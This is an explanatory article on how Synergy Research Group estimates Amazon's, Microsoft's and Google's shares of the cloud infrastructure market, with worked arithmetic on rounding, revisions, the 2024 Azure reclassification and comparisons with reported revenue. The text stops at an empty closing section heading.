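# Synergy Research Group's quarterly estimates of cloud market share for Amazon, Microsoft and Google

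## What does Synergy count, and how does it arrive at a share?

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power, storage and software over a network, so that a business uses machines in a provider's data centres instead of its own. Three American companies take most of the money: Amazon, through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS); Microsoft, through Azure; and Google, through Google Cloud. Every quarter, Synergy Research Group, a market research firm in Reno, Nevada, estimates each provider's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services, which are a large part of this business. For the third quarter of 2026, it put Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16% of a $168 billion market, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* for the trade publication CRN. These shares are estimates because companies report revenue by their own divisions, not by Synergy's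 categories.

### The firm and its calendar

Jeremy Duke founded Synergy in 1999, according to Daily Research News Online, a news service for the market research trade. TechInsights, a semiconductor research company in Ottawa, has since bought the firm, according to *M&A* by Seward & Kissel, the buyer's lawyers. Synergy sells subscriptions to a database of market figures. Its users include technology companies, Wall Street firms and government institutions, according to TechInsights' *Cloud, Collaboration & Data Center Intelligence*. The quarterly press release is free and contains a few headline numbers and a comment, usually from John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, who also answers journalists by email.

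Synergy publishes its release about a month after the quarter ends, within days of the big companies' earnings. In 2026 the second quarter closed on 30 June and Synergy published on 30 July. That autumn, the Russian trade site ServerNews covered Amazon's third-quarter results on 30 October in *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026), and Synergy's estimate for the whole market a day later in *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). Subscribers wait longer for the detail, which TechInsights promises five to eight weeks after the quarter closes. For the third quarter, that means between 4 and 25 November.

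Synergy publishes its estimates soon after a quarter ends, when, as it notes in its releases, "most" of the major providers have reported, so part of the total covers companies that have not. Oracle, which had 4% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, has a financial year that ends on 31 May, so its quarters never line up with calendar quarters. The results it published in September 2026 stopped at the end of August. To calculate a July-to-September share, Synergy must either estimate Oracle's September figures or use Oracle's own quarter in place of the calendar one.

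### What counts as cloud infrastructure

*Cloud Infrastructure Services*, Synergy Research Group's description of its subscription programme, divides the market into infrastructure as a service (IaaS), platform as a service (PaaS) and hosted private cloud. IaaS and PaaS together make up the public cloud. Synergy treats software as a service (SaaS) as a separate market.

| Segment | What the customer pays for | Everyday example | In Synergy's whole market? | In public cloud? |
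|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Computing, storage and networking for rent | A shop rents extra servers to keep its website up before Christmas | Yes | Yes |
| PaaS | Databases, development tools and similar services on which customers build software | A start-up builds a delivery app on a database that the provider runs and backs up | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted private cloud | Cloud infrastructure that a provider runs for one customer alone | A bank pays an outside firm to run servers that no other customer shares | Yes | No |
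| SaaS | Finished applications used over the internet | A sales clerk opens the company's customer records in a web browser | No | No |

A company can earn revenue from both PaaS and SaaS. Salesforce is best known for its sales and marketing applications, which are SaaS, but it also sells Heroku and Force.com, on which developers build their own software. *Torrid Cloud Growth Continues* (Darrow, Fortune, 2017) gave those two as examples of PaaS when describing Synergy's categories. Salesforce's 2% share of the infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026 presumably reflects only its PaaS revenue.

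The line between IaaS and PaaS matters much less, because Synergy adds the two together in its headline figures. A customer who rents a database also uses the computing and storage beneath it, and providers can book the revenue from that use under either category. *Cloud services market study* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that AWS and Google book it under PaaS, while Microsoft books it under IaaS. Microsoft therefore looks larger in IaaS, and smaller in PaaS, than it would under its rivals' bookkeeping. Revenue that moves from PaaS to SaaS, however, drops out of the market Synergy measures, and in 2024 Synergy moved some of Azure's revenue this way.

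Synergy's count excludes two other kinds of cloud business. Dinsdale told Darrow that the firm puts Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Cisco in a separate category because they sell hardware and software that others use to build clouds. The count also leaves out the providers' use of their own machines, so a server that answers Google searches adds nothing to Google's share. Synergy noted in *2017 Review Shows $180 billion Cloud Market Growing at 24% Annually* (2018) that the infrastructure behind cloud services also supports search, social networking, email, online shopping and games.

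Companies that sell access to AI models now appear in the ranking too. For the third quarter of 2026, Synergy gave SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, 3% of the market, Anthropic 2% and OpenAI about 1%. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips), had 2%. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as "platform-centric providers" that offer cloud-like access to models and development tools, which is close to PaaS. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) included chatbot subscriptions, which it called "SaaS-like", in a separate estimate of neocloud revenue. By the definitions above, these subscriptions should not count toward the infrastructure market, but the quarterly releases don't make clear whether Synergy excludes them.

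### From revenue to share

A provider's share is its estimated revenue from these services divided by the estimated revenue of all providers:

share of provider *i* = *R*ᵢ ÷ (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ)

Synergy counts each provider's combined quarterly revenue from IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud, and it tracks more than 120 providers. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports a total of $143.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and a 28% share for Amazon. Multiplying the two gives an implied revenue of about $40 billion for Amazon.

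Synergy's total depends on which firms it includes. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) bought UK data from Synergy and a rival, International Data Corporation (IDC), and compared the two in its *Appendix D*. Synergy listed fewer PaaS firms than IDC and left out some that the CMA regarded as genuine PaaS providers. Unless Synergy allows for such firms elsewhere, omitting them shrinks the total and raises every other firm's share. The effect on Amazon or Microsoft is probably slight, since the missing firms tend to be small.

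Synergy's formula uses revenue, so it measures sales rather than servers, chips or users. A provider that halved its prices and rented out the same number of machines would lose share. Synergy measures physical capacity in a separate product, which covers data centre sites and megawatts, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Market Tracker*. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 57% of the capacity of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that the biggest internet companies run. Meta comes next by capacity but is not among the providers Haranas listed with roughly 1% or more of cloud revenue.

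Adding up sales can also count the same spending twice. Snowflake, a data management company with about 1% of Synergy's market, runs its service on servers rented from the large cloud providers. The rent is part of those providers' revenue and also part of Snowflake's, since Snowflake has to recover it in its prices. Unless Synergy subtracts the rent, its market total is larger than what final customers spent. Synergy's public descriptions of the data don't make clear whether it does.

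### How Synergy divides up company accounts

To calculate a share, Synergy has to split each company's revenue among the segments, and it publishes very little about how it does so. An outside analyst working from published results must rely heavily on judgement, because the split is hard even for the companies themselves. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand revenue figures from 11 of them, and not all could supply a breakdown by service, by product category and by IaaS or PaaS. Some could not separate private from public cloud. When the CMA asked later, Oracle supplied revenue only for groups of services, and IBM also had no figures for individual services.

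Neither Synergy nor Dinsdale appears to have published an account of how the firm makes the split. The nearest thing is a footnote to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), where the firm disclosed that it had reviewed its treatment of Azure and restated some of the revenue as SaaS, which lowered Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure services. Synergy did not say how much revenue it moved, which services were affected or what rule it applied.

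Subscribers see much more detail, but apparently still not enough to retrace how Synergy classifies services. They get quarterly shares for each segment, regional and national figures, five-year forecasts and more than ten years of history. In the UK data that Ofcom bought, Synergy divided IaaS into storage, computing, networking and "other", and PaaS into analytics, databases, the internet of things and "other". In each category it estimated revenue and shares for named companies, around 40 in IaaS and between 20 and 30 in PaaS. Ofcom had no list of which cloud services belonged to which category, only some examples that Synergy supplied. When Ofcom bought a later edition, it found that Synergy had restated the figures for 2020 and 2021, though not by enough to matter for Ofcom's analysis.

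Gartner, a rival firm, is somewhat more open about its methods. It says it combines surveys and briefings from vendors with financial disclosures, trade association material and government statistics. It says separately that it does not use published accounts "as-is" but adjusts them to fit its own market definitions. These explanations describe the inputs, but nobody could reproduce a Gartner market share from them either.

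### Two denominators

Synergy measures the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the big three, against two totals. For the second quarter of 2026, it gave them 28%, 20% and 15% of the whole market, or 63% together. In the same release, it put them at 67% of public cloud. That share is higher because the big three are weaker in hosted private cloud, for which Darrow named IBM and Rackspace as typical suppliers. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* mistakenly gave the 67% as a share of all cloud infrastructure spending.

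The release describes public cloud only as "the bulk" of the market, but the two percentages put a ceiling on its size. Write *M* for the whole market and *P* for public cloud. The big three's public cloud revenue is 0.67*P*, and it cannot be larger than all their revenue in the market, which is 0.63*M*. So:

0.67*P* ≤ 0.63*M*, and therefore *P* ≤ (0.63 ÷ 0.67)*M* ≈ 0.94*M*

Public cloud was at most about 94% of the market, or $135 billion, and hosted private cloud was at least 6%, or nearly $9 billion. Public cloud would be 94% only if the big three sold no hosted private cloud. If one of their 63 percentage points came from hosted private cloud, public cloud would be 62/67 of the market, or 92.5%.

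The growth rates for the same quarter are consistent with this. Over the year, the whole market grew by 43% and public cloud by 47%. If the market was worth 100 a year earlier and hosted private cloud did not grow, public cloud supplied all 43 units of growth. At a growth rate of 47%, it must have risen from about 91.5 to 134.5, which is 94% of the new total of 143. If hosted private cloud also grew, public cloud made up a smaller part of the total.

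### Rounding

Those calculations treat the published percentages as exact, but Synergy rounds them to whole numbers. Amazon's 28% could be anything from 27.5% to 28.5%, a range of $1.4 billion in that quarter. The sum of three rounded shares can be off by up to 1.5 percentage points. In the second quarter of 2026, the big three therefore had between 61.5% and 64.5% of the whole market, and between 66.5% and 67.5% of public cloud. The ceiling on public cloud could then be anywhere from 91% to 97% of the market.

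Because of rounding, Synergy's individual shares don't always add up to its combined share. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy gave Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, which add up to 62%, but Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share at 63%. Both can be right, because shares of 29.3%, 20.3% and 13.2% would round to 29%, 20% and 13%, while their sum, 62.8%, would round to 63%. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q3 2025* gave 62%, the sum of the rounded shares. Rounding has a much larger proportional effect on small providers' figures. For example, Anthropic's 2% of $168 billion could mean anything from $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion in the quarter.

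Some discrepancies seem too large to come from rounding. In November 2024, Synergy reported third-quarter shares of 31%, 20% and 13% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which add up to 64%. A year later, it put their combined share for that same quarter at 62%. Shares that round to 31%, 20% and 13% must total at least 62.5%, which would normally round to 63%, so Synergy almost certainly revised its estimates in between.

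## How have the shares moved, and how much of the movement is real?

Synergy revises its estimates, so the shares now in its subscriber database can differ from those it announced at the time. The table below gives shares as Synergy first published them, for about one quarter a year, with full-year figures for 2014 and 2015. The text of Synergy's releases omits some individual shares. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported the missing shares for 2018, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft gains market share* (2023) reported those for 2022. For 2020, ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending surges 33% in Q3* gave only a joint figure of 17% for Google, Alibaba and Tencent. The combined share is Synergy's own figure where it announced one, and otherwise the sum of the three companies' rounded shares.

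| Period | Market size | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Combined share of the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2013 | over $2.5bn (IaaS and PaaS only) | – | – | – | – |
| 2014, full year | over $16bn | 28% | 10% | 5% | 43% |
| 2015, full year | over $23bn | 31% | 9% | 4% | 44% |
| Q3 2016 | over $8bn | – | – | – | – |
| Q2 2017 | almost $11bn | 34% | 11% | 5% | 50% |
| Q3 2018 | over $17bn | 34% | 14% | 7% | 55% |
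| Q4 2019 | over $27bn | 33% | 18% | – | – |
| Q3 2020 | $32.8bn | 33% | over 18% | – | – |
| Q3 2021 | $45.4bn | 33% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| Q3 2022 | $57.5bn | 34% | 21% | 11% | 66% |
| Q3 2023 | $68.1bn | about 32% | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| Q2 2024 | $79.1bn | 32% | 23% | 12% | 67% |
| *Break: 2024 reclassification* | | | | | |
| Q3 2024 | $83.8bn | 31% | 20% | 13% | 64% |
| Q3 2025 | $106.9bn | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
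| Q3 2026 | $168bn | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

The row for 2016 is empty because Synergy announced shares of narrower markets that autumn and winter. Synergy Research Group's *Amazon Dominates Public IaaS and Ahead in PaaS* (2016) put Amazon's share of public IaaS at 45% in the third quarter, and its *Microsoft, Google and IBM Public Cloud Surge* (2017) put Amazon's share of public cloud at over 40% in the fourth. Comparing those figures with the 34% for mid-2017 would give the false impression that Amazon's share had collapsed.

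### Amazon's long lead

In November 2013, Synergy ranked the leading companies without giving percentage shares. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce together had about 15% less revenue than Amazon, according to Synergy's *IBM, Microsoft and Google Make Little Headway Against Amazon's IaaS/PaaS Dominance* (2013). Amazon's lead narrowed in the second quarter of 2014, when AWS's cloud revenue did not grow from the previous quarter. In Synergy's *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Leap; Amazon is Still Way Out in Front* (2014), Dinsdale attributed the pause to price cuts. The pause was short, and AWS grew by 25% in the fourth quarter alone, which raised its share to a five-year high of 30%, according to Synergy's *AWS Market Share Reaches Five-Year High Despite Microsoft Growth Surge* (2015).

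Amazon's share reached 34% in mid-2017 and stayed between 32% and 34% for about six years. Because the market was growing so fast, Amazon's implied quarterly revenue still rose from about $3.7 billion in the second quarter of 2017 to about $22 billion in the third quarter of 2023. Its share then fell to 31% at the end of 2023, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI Propels Cloud Growth, Digital Infrastructure Investment to New Heights*.

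### Microsoft's rise, IBM's decline and Google's late gains

Microsoft gained the most market share in those years. Its revenue in this market was less than a quarter of Amazon's at the start of 2016 and nearly half by mid-2019, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Service Spending Still Growing Almost 40% per Year* (2019). Its share rose by almost nine percentage points between the end of 2017 and the end of 2021, to 21%, according to Synergy's *As Quarterly Cloud Spending Jumps to Over $50B, Microsoft Looms Larger* (2022). A year later its share was 23%.

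Microsoft and Google took most of their added share from providers outside the big three, while Amazon's share barely moved. Those other providers' combined share fell from 50% of the whole market in late 2017 to 34% in the third quarter of 2022, although their revenue tripled over the same period, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q3 Cloud Spending Up Over $11 Billion from 2021 Despite Major Headwinds* (2022).

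IBM's decline is the clearest change. Synergy used to include IBM in a "big four" whose combined share of the whole market rose from 41% in mid-2013 to 54% two years later, according to *The Big Four Cloud Providers are Leaving the Rest of the Market* (2015). IBM still had 8% in the second quarter of 2017, against Google's 5%, mainly because it led in hosted private cloud, according to *The Leading Cloud Providers Continue to Run Away with the Market* (2017). Google caught up in 2018, when each had 7%. IBM's share had fallen to 3% by the end of 2022, according to Capacity Media's *Microsoft, Google up, Amazon flat in Synergy cloud survey* (2023). It was about 1% in the third quarter of 2026.

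IBM's share could have fallen even if its sales in this market had not. In November 2025, Synergy Research Group described those sales as essentially static. Three percent of the $61.6 billion market of late 2022 is about $1.8 billion, which is only 1.1% of $168 billion.

Google's share grew slowly until late 2025. It took seven years to rise from 5% to 10% and another three to reach 13%. It was still 13% in the third quarter of 2025, then rose three percentage points in a year.

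### Revisions and exchange rates

Some of the movement in the table reflects revisions to Synergy's estimates, not changes in the market. Between 2014 and 2015, Microsoft appears to slip from 10% to 9% and Google from 5% to 4%. Yet Synergy Research Group's *AWS Remains Dominant Despite Microsoft and Google Growth Surges* (2016) reports that both had by far the highest growth rates among the leaders. A company that outgrows the market gains share, so Synergy must have later lowered its 2014 estimates for both companies. It seems to have lowered its estimate of the total market as well. The market grew 52% to a little over $23 billion in 2015, which implies less than $16 billion for 2014, and Synergy had originally announced more than that.

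Synergy's estimates for the third quarter of 2021 also changed. The shares in *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) add up to 63% of the whole market, but a year later Synergy gave 61% for that quarter. The big three's combined share therefore rose three points over the following year by the figures as first published, and five points by Synergy's own comparison.

Exchange rates matter too, because Synergy measures the market in dollars, and the dollar was unusually strong in 2022. Synergy estimated that the market would have grown by over 30% in the year to the third quarter at constant exchange rates, instead of 24%. A strong dollar reduces the dollar value of sales made in other currencies. This lowers the figures for Alibaba and Tencent, which earn mostly in yuan, more than those for Amazon, which earns a large part of its revenue in the United States. Synergy also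 described the Chinese market as severely restricted that year. Some of the big three's gain in 2022 probably came from these two effects rather than from customers switching providers.

### The 2024 reclassification

The largest break came in 2024. Synergy put Microsoft at 25% in the first quarter, 23% in the second and 20% in the third. In a footnote to the third-quarter release, Synergy disclosed that it had moved some Azure revenue to SaaS, which raised Microsoft's share of the separate SaaS market. The big three's combined share of public cloud fell from 73% to 68% in one quarter.

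| Quarter | Microsoft's share of the whole market | Combined share of the whole market | Combined share of public cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 25% | 67% | 72% |
| Q2 2024 | 23% | 67% | 73% |
| *Break: 2024 reclassification* | | | |
| Q3 2024 | 20% | 64% | 68% |
| Q2 2025 | 20% | 63% | 68% |
| Q4 2025 | 21% | 63% | 68% |
| Q1 2026 | 21% | 63% | 67% |
| Q2 2026 | 20% | 63% | 67% |

Synergy noted in the same release that Microsoft was still growing faster than Amazon, so the drop in its share did not mean that Azure had suddenly lost customers. If Microsoft would otherwise have kept its 23%, the three-point drop was worth about $2.5 billion in the quarter, or between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion after allowing for rounding.

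The footnote does not obviously account for the earlier drop, from 25% to 23%. The 25% comes from Synergy Research Group's *Huge Cloud Market Sees a Strong Bounce in Growth Rate* (2024), published in April. In August, in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Stays Strong in Q2* (2024), Dinsdale said only that Microsoft's share had "dropped a little". But the two releases imply that Microsoft's revenue fell from $19.1 billion to $18.2 billion while the market grew, and that fall is slightly more than rounding alone could produce. An actual decline in sales seems unlikely for a business growing this quickly from year to year. Synergy may have started to lower its Azure estimates before it disclosed the change. (Microsoft also changed its own reporting of Azure in 2024.)

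The market total is harder to explain. Taking out some Azure revenue should have lowered the total for earlier quarters by a few billion dollars, but the total hardly moved:

- In November 2024, Synergy reported a market of $83.8 billion, up $15.7 billion in a year. That implies $68.1 billion for the third quarter of 2023, exactly the figure it had first published in *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023).
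- The same release gave $313 billion for the latest four quarters. The totals first published for those quarters, three of them before the reclassification, also add up to about $313 billion.
- Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Jumped to $330 billion in 2024* (2025) put the market's growth since 2022 at $102 billion, which implies $228 billion for 2022. The figure in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Spending Growth Rate Slows But Q4 Still Up By $10 Billion* (2023) was $227 billion.

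If the total stayed the same and Microsoft's share of it fell, the share of at least one other provider must have risen. Synergy first put the big three at 66% of the whole market for the third quarter of 2023, and now puts them at 61% for that quarter. On a total of $68.1 billion, that raises the estimate of all other providers' revenue from about $23 billion to about $27 billion. Synergy must have raised its estimates for some of them or added providers it had not counted before, either during the reclassification or in the year after it, but the footnote mentions neither change.

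These changes are large enough to reverse the trend. In the figures as first published, the big three's combined share of the whole market fell from 66% in the third quarter of 2023 to 64% a year later and 63% the year after that. In Synergy's restated series, it rose from 61% to 62% and then 63% over the same three quarters. The restated series is the better guide because it applies one definition throughout, and it shows the big three still gaining share until late 2025.

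Amazon's decline does not depend on the Azure change in the same way. By Synergy's restated figures, its share averaged a little over 32% in 2021 and just under 30% in the four quarters to September 2025. Microsoft's rise before 2024 is less certain. Synergy has not published restated Microsoft shares for those years, so non-subscribers cannot tell how much of the climb to 25% came from services it would now count as SaaS.

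### Two meanings of "two thirds"

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two thirds of the whole cloud market in early 2024, under Synergy's old definition. Synergy put their combined share at 67% for the last quarter of 2023, and its individual shares for the next two quarters also add up to 67%. Since the reclassification, the three have had 67–68% of public cloud, which excludes hosted private cloud, and at most about 64% of the whole market.

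The 67% of early 2024 and the 67% of mid-2026 have different denominators and treat Azure differently, so the match doesn't show that concentration has stayed the same. The proper comparison for the recent public cloud figure is the 72–73% that Synergy published for public cloud in 2022, 2023 and the first half of 2024. Most of the drop from that level came in the single quarter of the reclassification.

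### How a growing company loses share

In the third quarter of 2026, the big three had 61% of the whole market, two percentage points less than a year earlier. This time Synergy announced no change of definition. Haranas reported that AWS's sales rose by 39% over the year and Azure's by 48%. Both companies lost share because the market grew by 55%.

The arithmetic is simple. If a company's revenue grows at rate *g* and the market at rate *m*, then:

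new share = old share × (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *m*)

This gives 29% × 1.39 ÷ 1.55 = 26% for Amazon and 20% × 1.48 ÷ 1.55 = 19% for Microsoft. Both match Synergy's published shares. To keep its 29%, Amazon would have needed about $5 billion more revenue in the quarter than Synergy's estimate implies.

The formula fits Google less well. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103%, which should have raised its share from 13% to 17%, but Synergy published 16%. Rounding could explain the gap, but only if last year's 13% was about 12.5% before rounding. Google's revenue figure also includes services outside Synergy's market, and those may have grown more slowly.

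Most of Amazon's loss came in the September quarter of 2026, when its share fell to 26% after holding at 28% since the end of 2025. The fall seems to be real rather than another revision, although Dinsdale had said in 2025 that shifts from one quarter to the next tend to be minimal. Amazon's accounts show that AWS's revenue rose by 9% from the previous quarter, from $42.2 billion to $46 billion, while Synergy's market total rose by 17%. At those rates, a 28% share falls to 26%.

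The total is less certain. Synergy has raised its figure for the third quarter of 2025 from $106.9 billion to about $108 billion, ServerNews reported, and it may also revise the $168 billion total. A revision would change every share calculated from it.

### Who gained

Google gained three points over the year. Oracle went from 3% to 4%, but rounding may exaggerate the gain, since a rise from 3.4% to 3.6% would be reported the same way. Its total cloud revenue grew by 62%, only a little faster than the market. Alibaba stayed at 4%, but its external cloud revenue grew by 45%, more slowly than the market, so it probably lost a fraction of a point that rounding hides.

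The rest of the gain went to companies that barely featured in the ranking two years earlier. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone* (2025) put CoreWeave's quarterly cloud revenue at a little over $1 billion in mid-2025, and Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put it at more than $1.5 billion by the end of that year. CoreWeave's 2% share in the third quarter of 2026 implies quarterly revenue of about $3.4 billion. Neoclouds as a group already had 5% of the whole market in the first quarter, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026).

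SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter, with 3% and 2%. SpaceX's share implies about $5 billion in quarterly revenue, yet in July Synergy had not named either SpaceX or xAI among the fastest-growing second-tier providers. Haranas linked the new ranking to SpaceX's purchase of xAI but did not report which of the company's sales Synergy counts. Some of the jump could come from Synergy's decision about what to count as part of the market.

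SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave together had about 7% of the whole market, or nearly $12 billion, ignoring any revenue Synergy may have counted twice. Without them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have had 61 of the remaining 93 percentage points, or about 66%. That is probably more than they had on the same basis a year earlier, when the three newcomers were much smaller, so as a group they were most likely still gaining share relative to the older cloud providers.

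## How well do the estimates match company accounts and rival estimates?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google now all publish quarterly cloud revenue, so anyone can compare it with the revenue that Synergy's shares imply. For the third quarter of 2026, Synergy's implied revenue is about 5% below the reported figure for Amazon, 4% below for Microsoft and 12% below for Google.

The table makes the same comparison for three quarters, with ranges that allow for the rounding of Synergy's shares. The companies' revenue for both third quarters comes from Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, and their revenue for the second quarter of 2026 comes from ServerNews (2026), *Microsoft изменила структуру отчётности и теперь будет сообщать данные об облаке Azure*.

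| Quarter | Provider | Synergy's share | Implied revenue | Reported revenue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Amazon (AWS) | 29% | $30.5–31.5bn | $33.0bn | $1.5–2.5bn |
| Q3 2025 | Microsoft (Azure) | 20% | $20.8–21.9bn | $22.4bn | $0.5–1.6bn |
| Q3 2025 | Google (Google Cloud) | 13% | $13.4–14.4bn | $15.2bn | $0.8–1.8bn |
| Q2 2026 | Amazon (AWS) | 28% | $39.4–40.9bn | $42.2bn | $1.3–2.8bn |
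| Q2 2026 | Microsoft (Azure) | 20% | $28.0–29.4bn | $29.4bn | $0–1.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | Google (Google Cloud) | 15% | $20.8–22.2bn | $24.8bn | $2.6–4.0bn |
| Q3 2026 | Amazon (AWS) | 26% | $42.8–44.5bn | $46.0bn | $1.5–3.2bn |
| Q3 2026 | Microsoft (Azure) | 19% | $31.1–32.8bn | $33.2bn | $0.4–2.1bn |
| Q3 2026 | Google (Google Cloud) | 16% | $26.0–27.7bn | $30.7bn | $3.0–4.7bn |

Every reported figure is at or above the top of its implied range, so rounding alone probably doesn't explain the differences. The pattern suggests that Synergy starts from the published accounts and subtracts revenue that falls outside its definition of the market.

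If so, a close match is only weak evidence that the shares are right. Synergy usually has the big three's results before it publishes, and multiplying a company's share by the market total only recovers Synergy's estimate of that company's revenue. The comparison does not test the total, which depends on more than 100 other providers. If Synergy overestimated the smaller providers' revenue, it would understate all three big companies' shares without changing the table.

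### What the reported figures include

The gap between Synergy's estimate for Amazon and AWS's reported revenue has stayed at about 5–6% of that revenue. AWS also sells consulting and some finished applications, such as its call-centre software Amazon Connect. Synergy may leave these out, but neither company publishes the amounts.

Google's gap is the largest, and one obvious reason is Workspace, the paid business version of Gmail, Google Docs and similar apps. ServerNews noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Workspace in Google Cloud's revenue. Under Synergy's definitions, it would count as software as a service (SaaS).

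Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Customers have long rented them in Google's data centres, which counts as IaaS. Google now sells complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres, and has agreed to supply them through Oracle and the infrastructure provider Crux AI. These sales look more like the hardware business of Hewlett Packard Enterprise or Cisco, which Synergy puts in a separate category. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no amount.

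If Synergy leaves out both Workspace and TPU systems, its estimate implies that the two together brought in at most $4.7 billion, or 15% of Google Cloud's revenue. Kurian said that Google Cloud Platform, the infrastructure and platform business, accounted for the "vast majority" of revenue, which is consistent with that limit but also with many other splits.

The change over the year is more informative. Google's gap was at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and at least $3.0 billion a year later, so it grew by at least two thirds. That would be very fast growth for office software, so Synergy probably leaves out at least some of the TPU system sales. This would also help explain why Google's share rose only to 16%, rather than the 17% suggested by its total cloud revenue growth. Neither Google nor Synergy has published figures that would show whether Synergy leaves these sales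 out.

Microsoft's gap is the smallest, probably because Microsoft has twice moved products that resemble SaaS out of Azure.

### How Azure became checkable

For years Microsoft published Azure's growth rate but not its revenue. Outside analysts had to guess a starting revenue figure and apply the growth rates to it, so any error in that figure carried through to later years. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive and a large shareholder, publicly called for clearer cloud reporting in 2015, according to Wallstreetcn's *微软财报大变革* (2026).

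Those errors could be large. In June 2023, documents from the court case over Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision indicated that Microsoft's cloud infrastructure revenue was $34 billion in the year to June 2022. The analyst firm theCUBE Research then cut its past Azure estimates by as much as 25% in some years. It cut its 2020 figure by nearly $8 billion and its 2023 figure by more than $20 billion, which lowered Azure's market share by seven to eight percentage points. Few other firms adjusted their numbers, according to theCUBE Research's *What Microsoft’s Financial Disclosures Reveal about Azure’s Market Position*.

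Synergy's estimates from that period also look high. Its 21% share for Microsoft at the end of 2021, in a market of just over $50 billion, implies about $10.5 billion for the quarter, while the court figure of $34 billion for the year averages $8.5 billion a quarter. The court figure seems to cover most of Azure, although theCUBE Research described it as IaaS revenue, in which case PaaS could account for the difference. Microsoft later reported $75 billion for all of Azure in fiscal 2025. Reaching that from $34 billion in three years requires growth of about 30% a year, close to the rates Microsoft was publishing for Azure as a whole.

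In August 2024 Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure by moving out Enterprise Mobility and Security, which is used to manage employees' logins and devices, and the per-user subscriptions to Power BI, a program for analysing data. The revenue forecast for Intelligent Cloud, the division that then contained Azure, fell by $4.8 billion for a single quarter, according to the news agency AFP's *Microsoft tweaks how it logs cloud revenue* (2024). Some of that reduction may have come from other parts of the division.

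Microsoft's growth figures give another indication of how much it removed. For the June quarter of 2024, it had said that AI services added 8 percentage points to Azure's growth. Under the new definition, they added 11. The contribution in points is:

extra AI revenue ÷ Azure revenue a year earlier

If the extra AI revenue was the same under both definitions, the new definition must have reduced the year-earlier Azure revenue to 8/11 of the old figure. Microsoft therefore removed about 27% of that revenue, or between 19% and 35% allowing for rounding.

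Synergy disclosed its own 2024 reclassification ten weeks after Microsoft's change. Microsoft had reclassified products sold per user, as SaaS usually is, so Synergy may have reclassified some of the same ones. But Synergy's adjustment was only about $2.5 billion a quarter, so the two companies probably classified some products differently.

Microsoft first published a dollar figure for Azure in July 2025, when it said that revenue from Azure and other cloud services had passed $75 billion in the year to June, up 34% (Foley, 2025, *What Microsoft’s Blowout Q4 Could Mean to Enterprise Customers*). In September 2026 it announced that it would publish this revenue every quarter (Nellis, 2026, *Microsoft to reveal Azure cloud sales in financial reporting shift*). It reported the first quarterly figure on 28 October, $33.2 billion for the September quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue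 surges 48% to $33.2B*).

Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure again at the same time. It removed cloud services for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, along with other developer services, the Security Copilot assistant and healthcare products, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*. Microsoft also restated its past results in an investor presentation. Under the new definition, Azure's revenue rose 40%, from $72.6 billion in fiscal 2025 to $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*. Wallstreetcn calculated growth of only about 33% because it compared the new figure of over $100 billion with the $75 billion reported under the old definition.

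### Testing Synergy against the $75 billion

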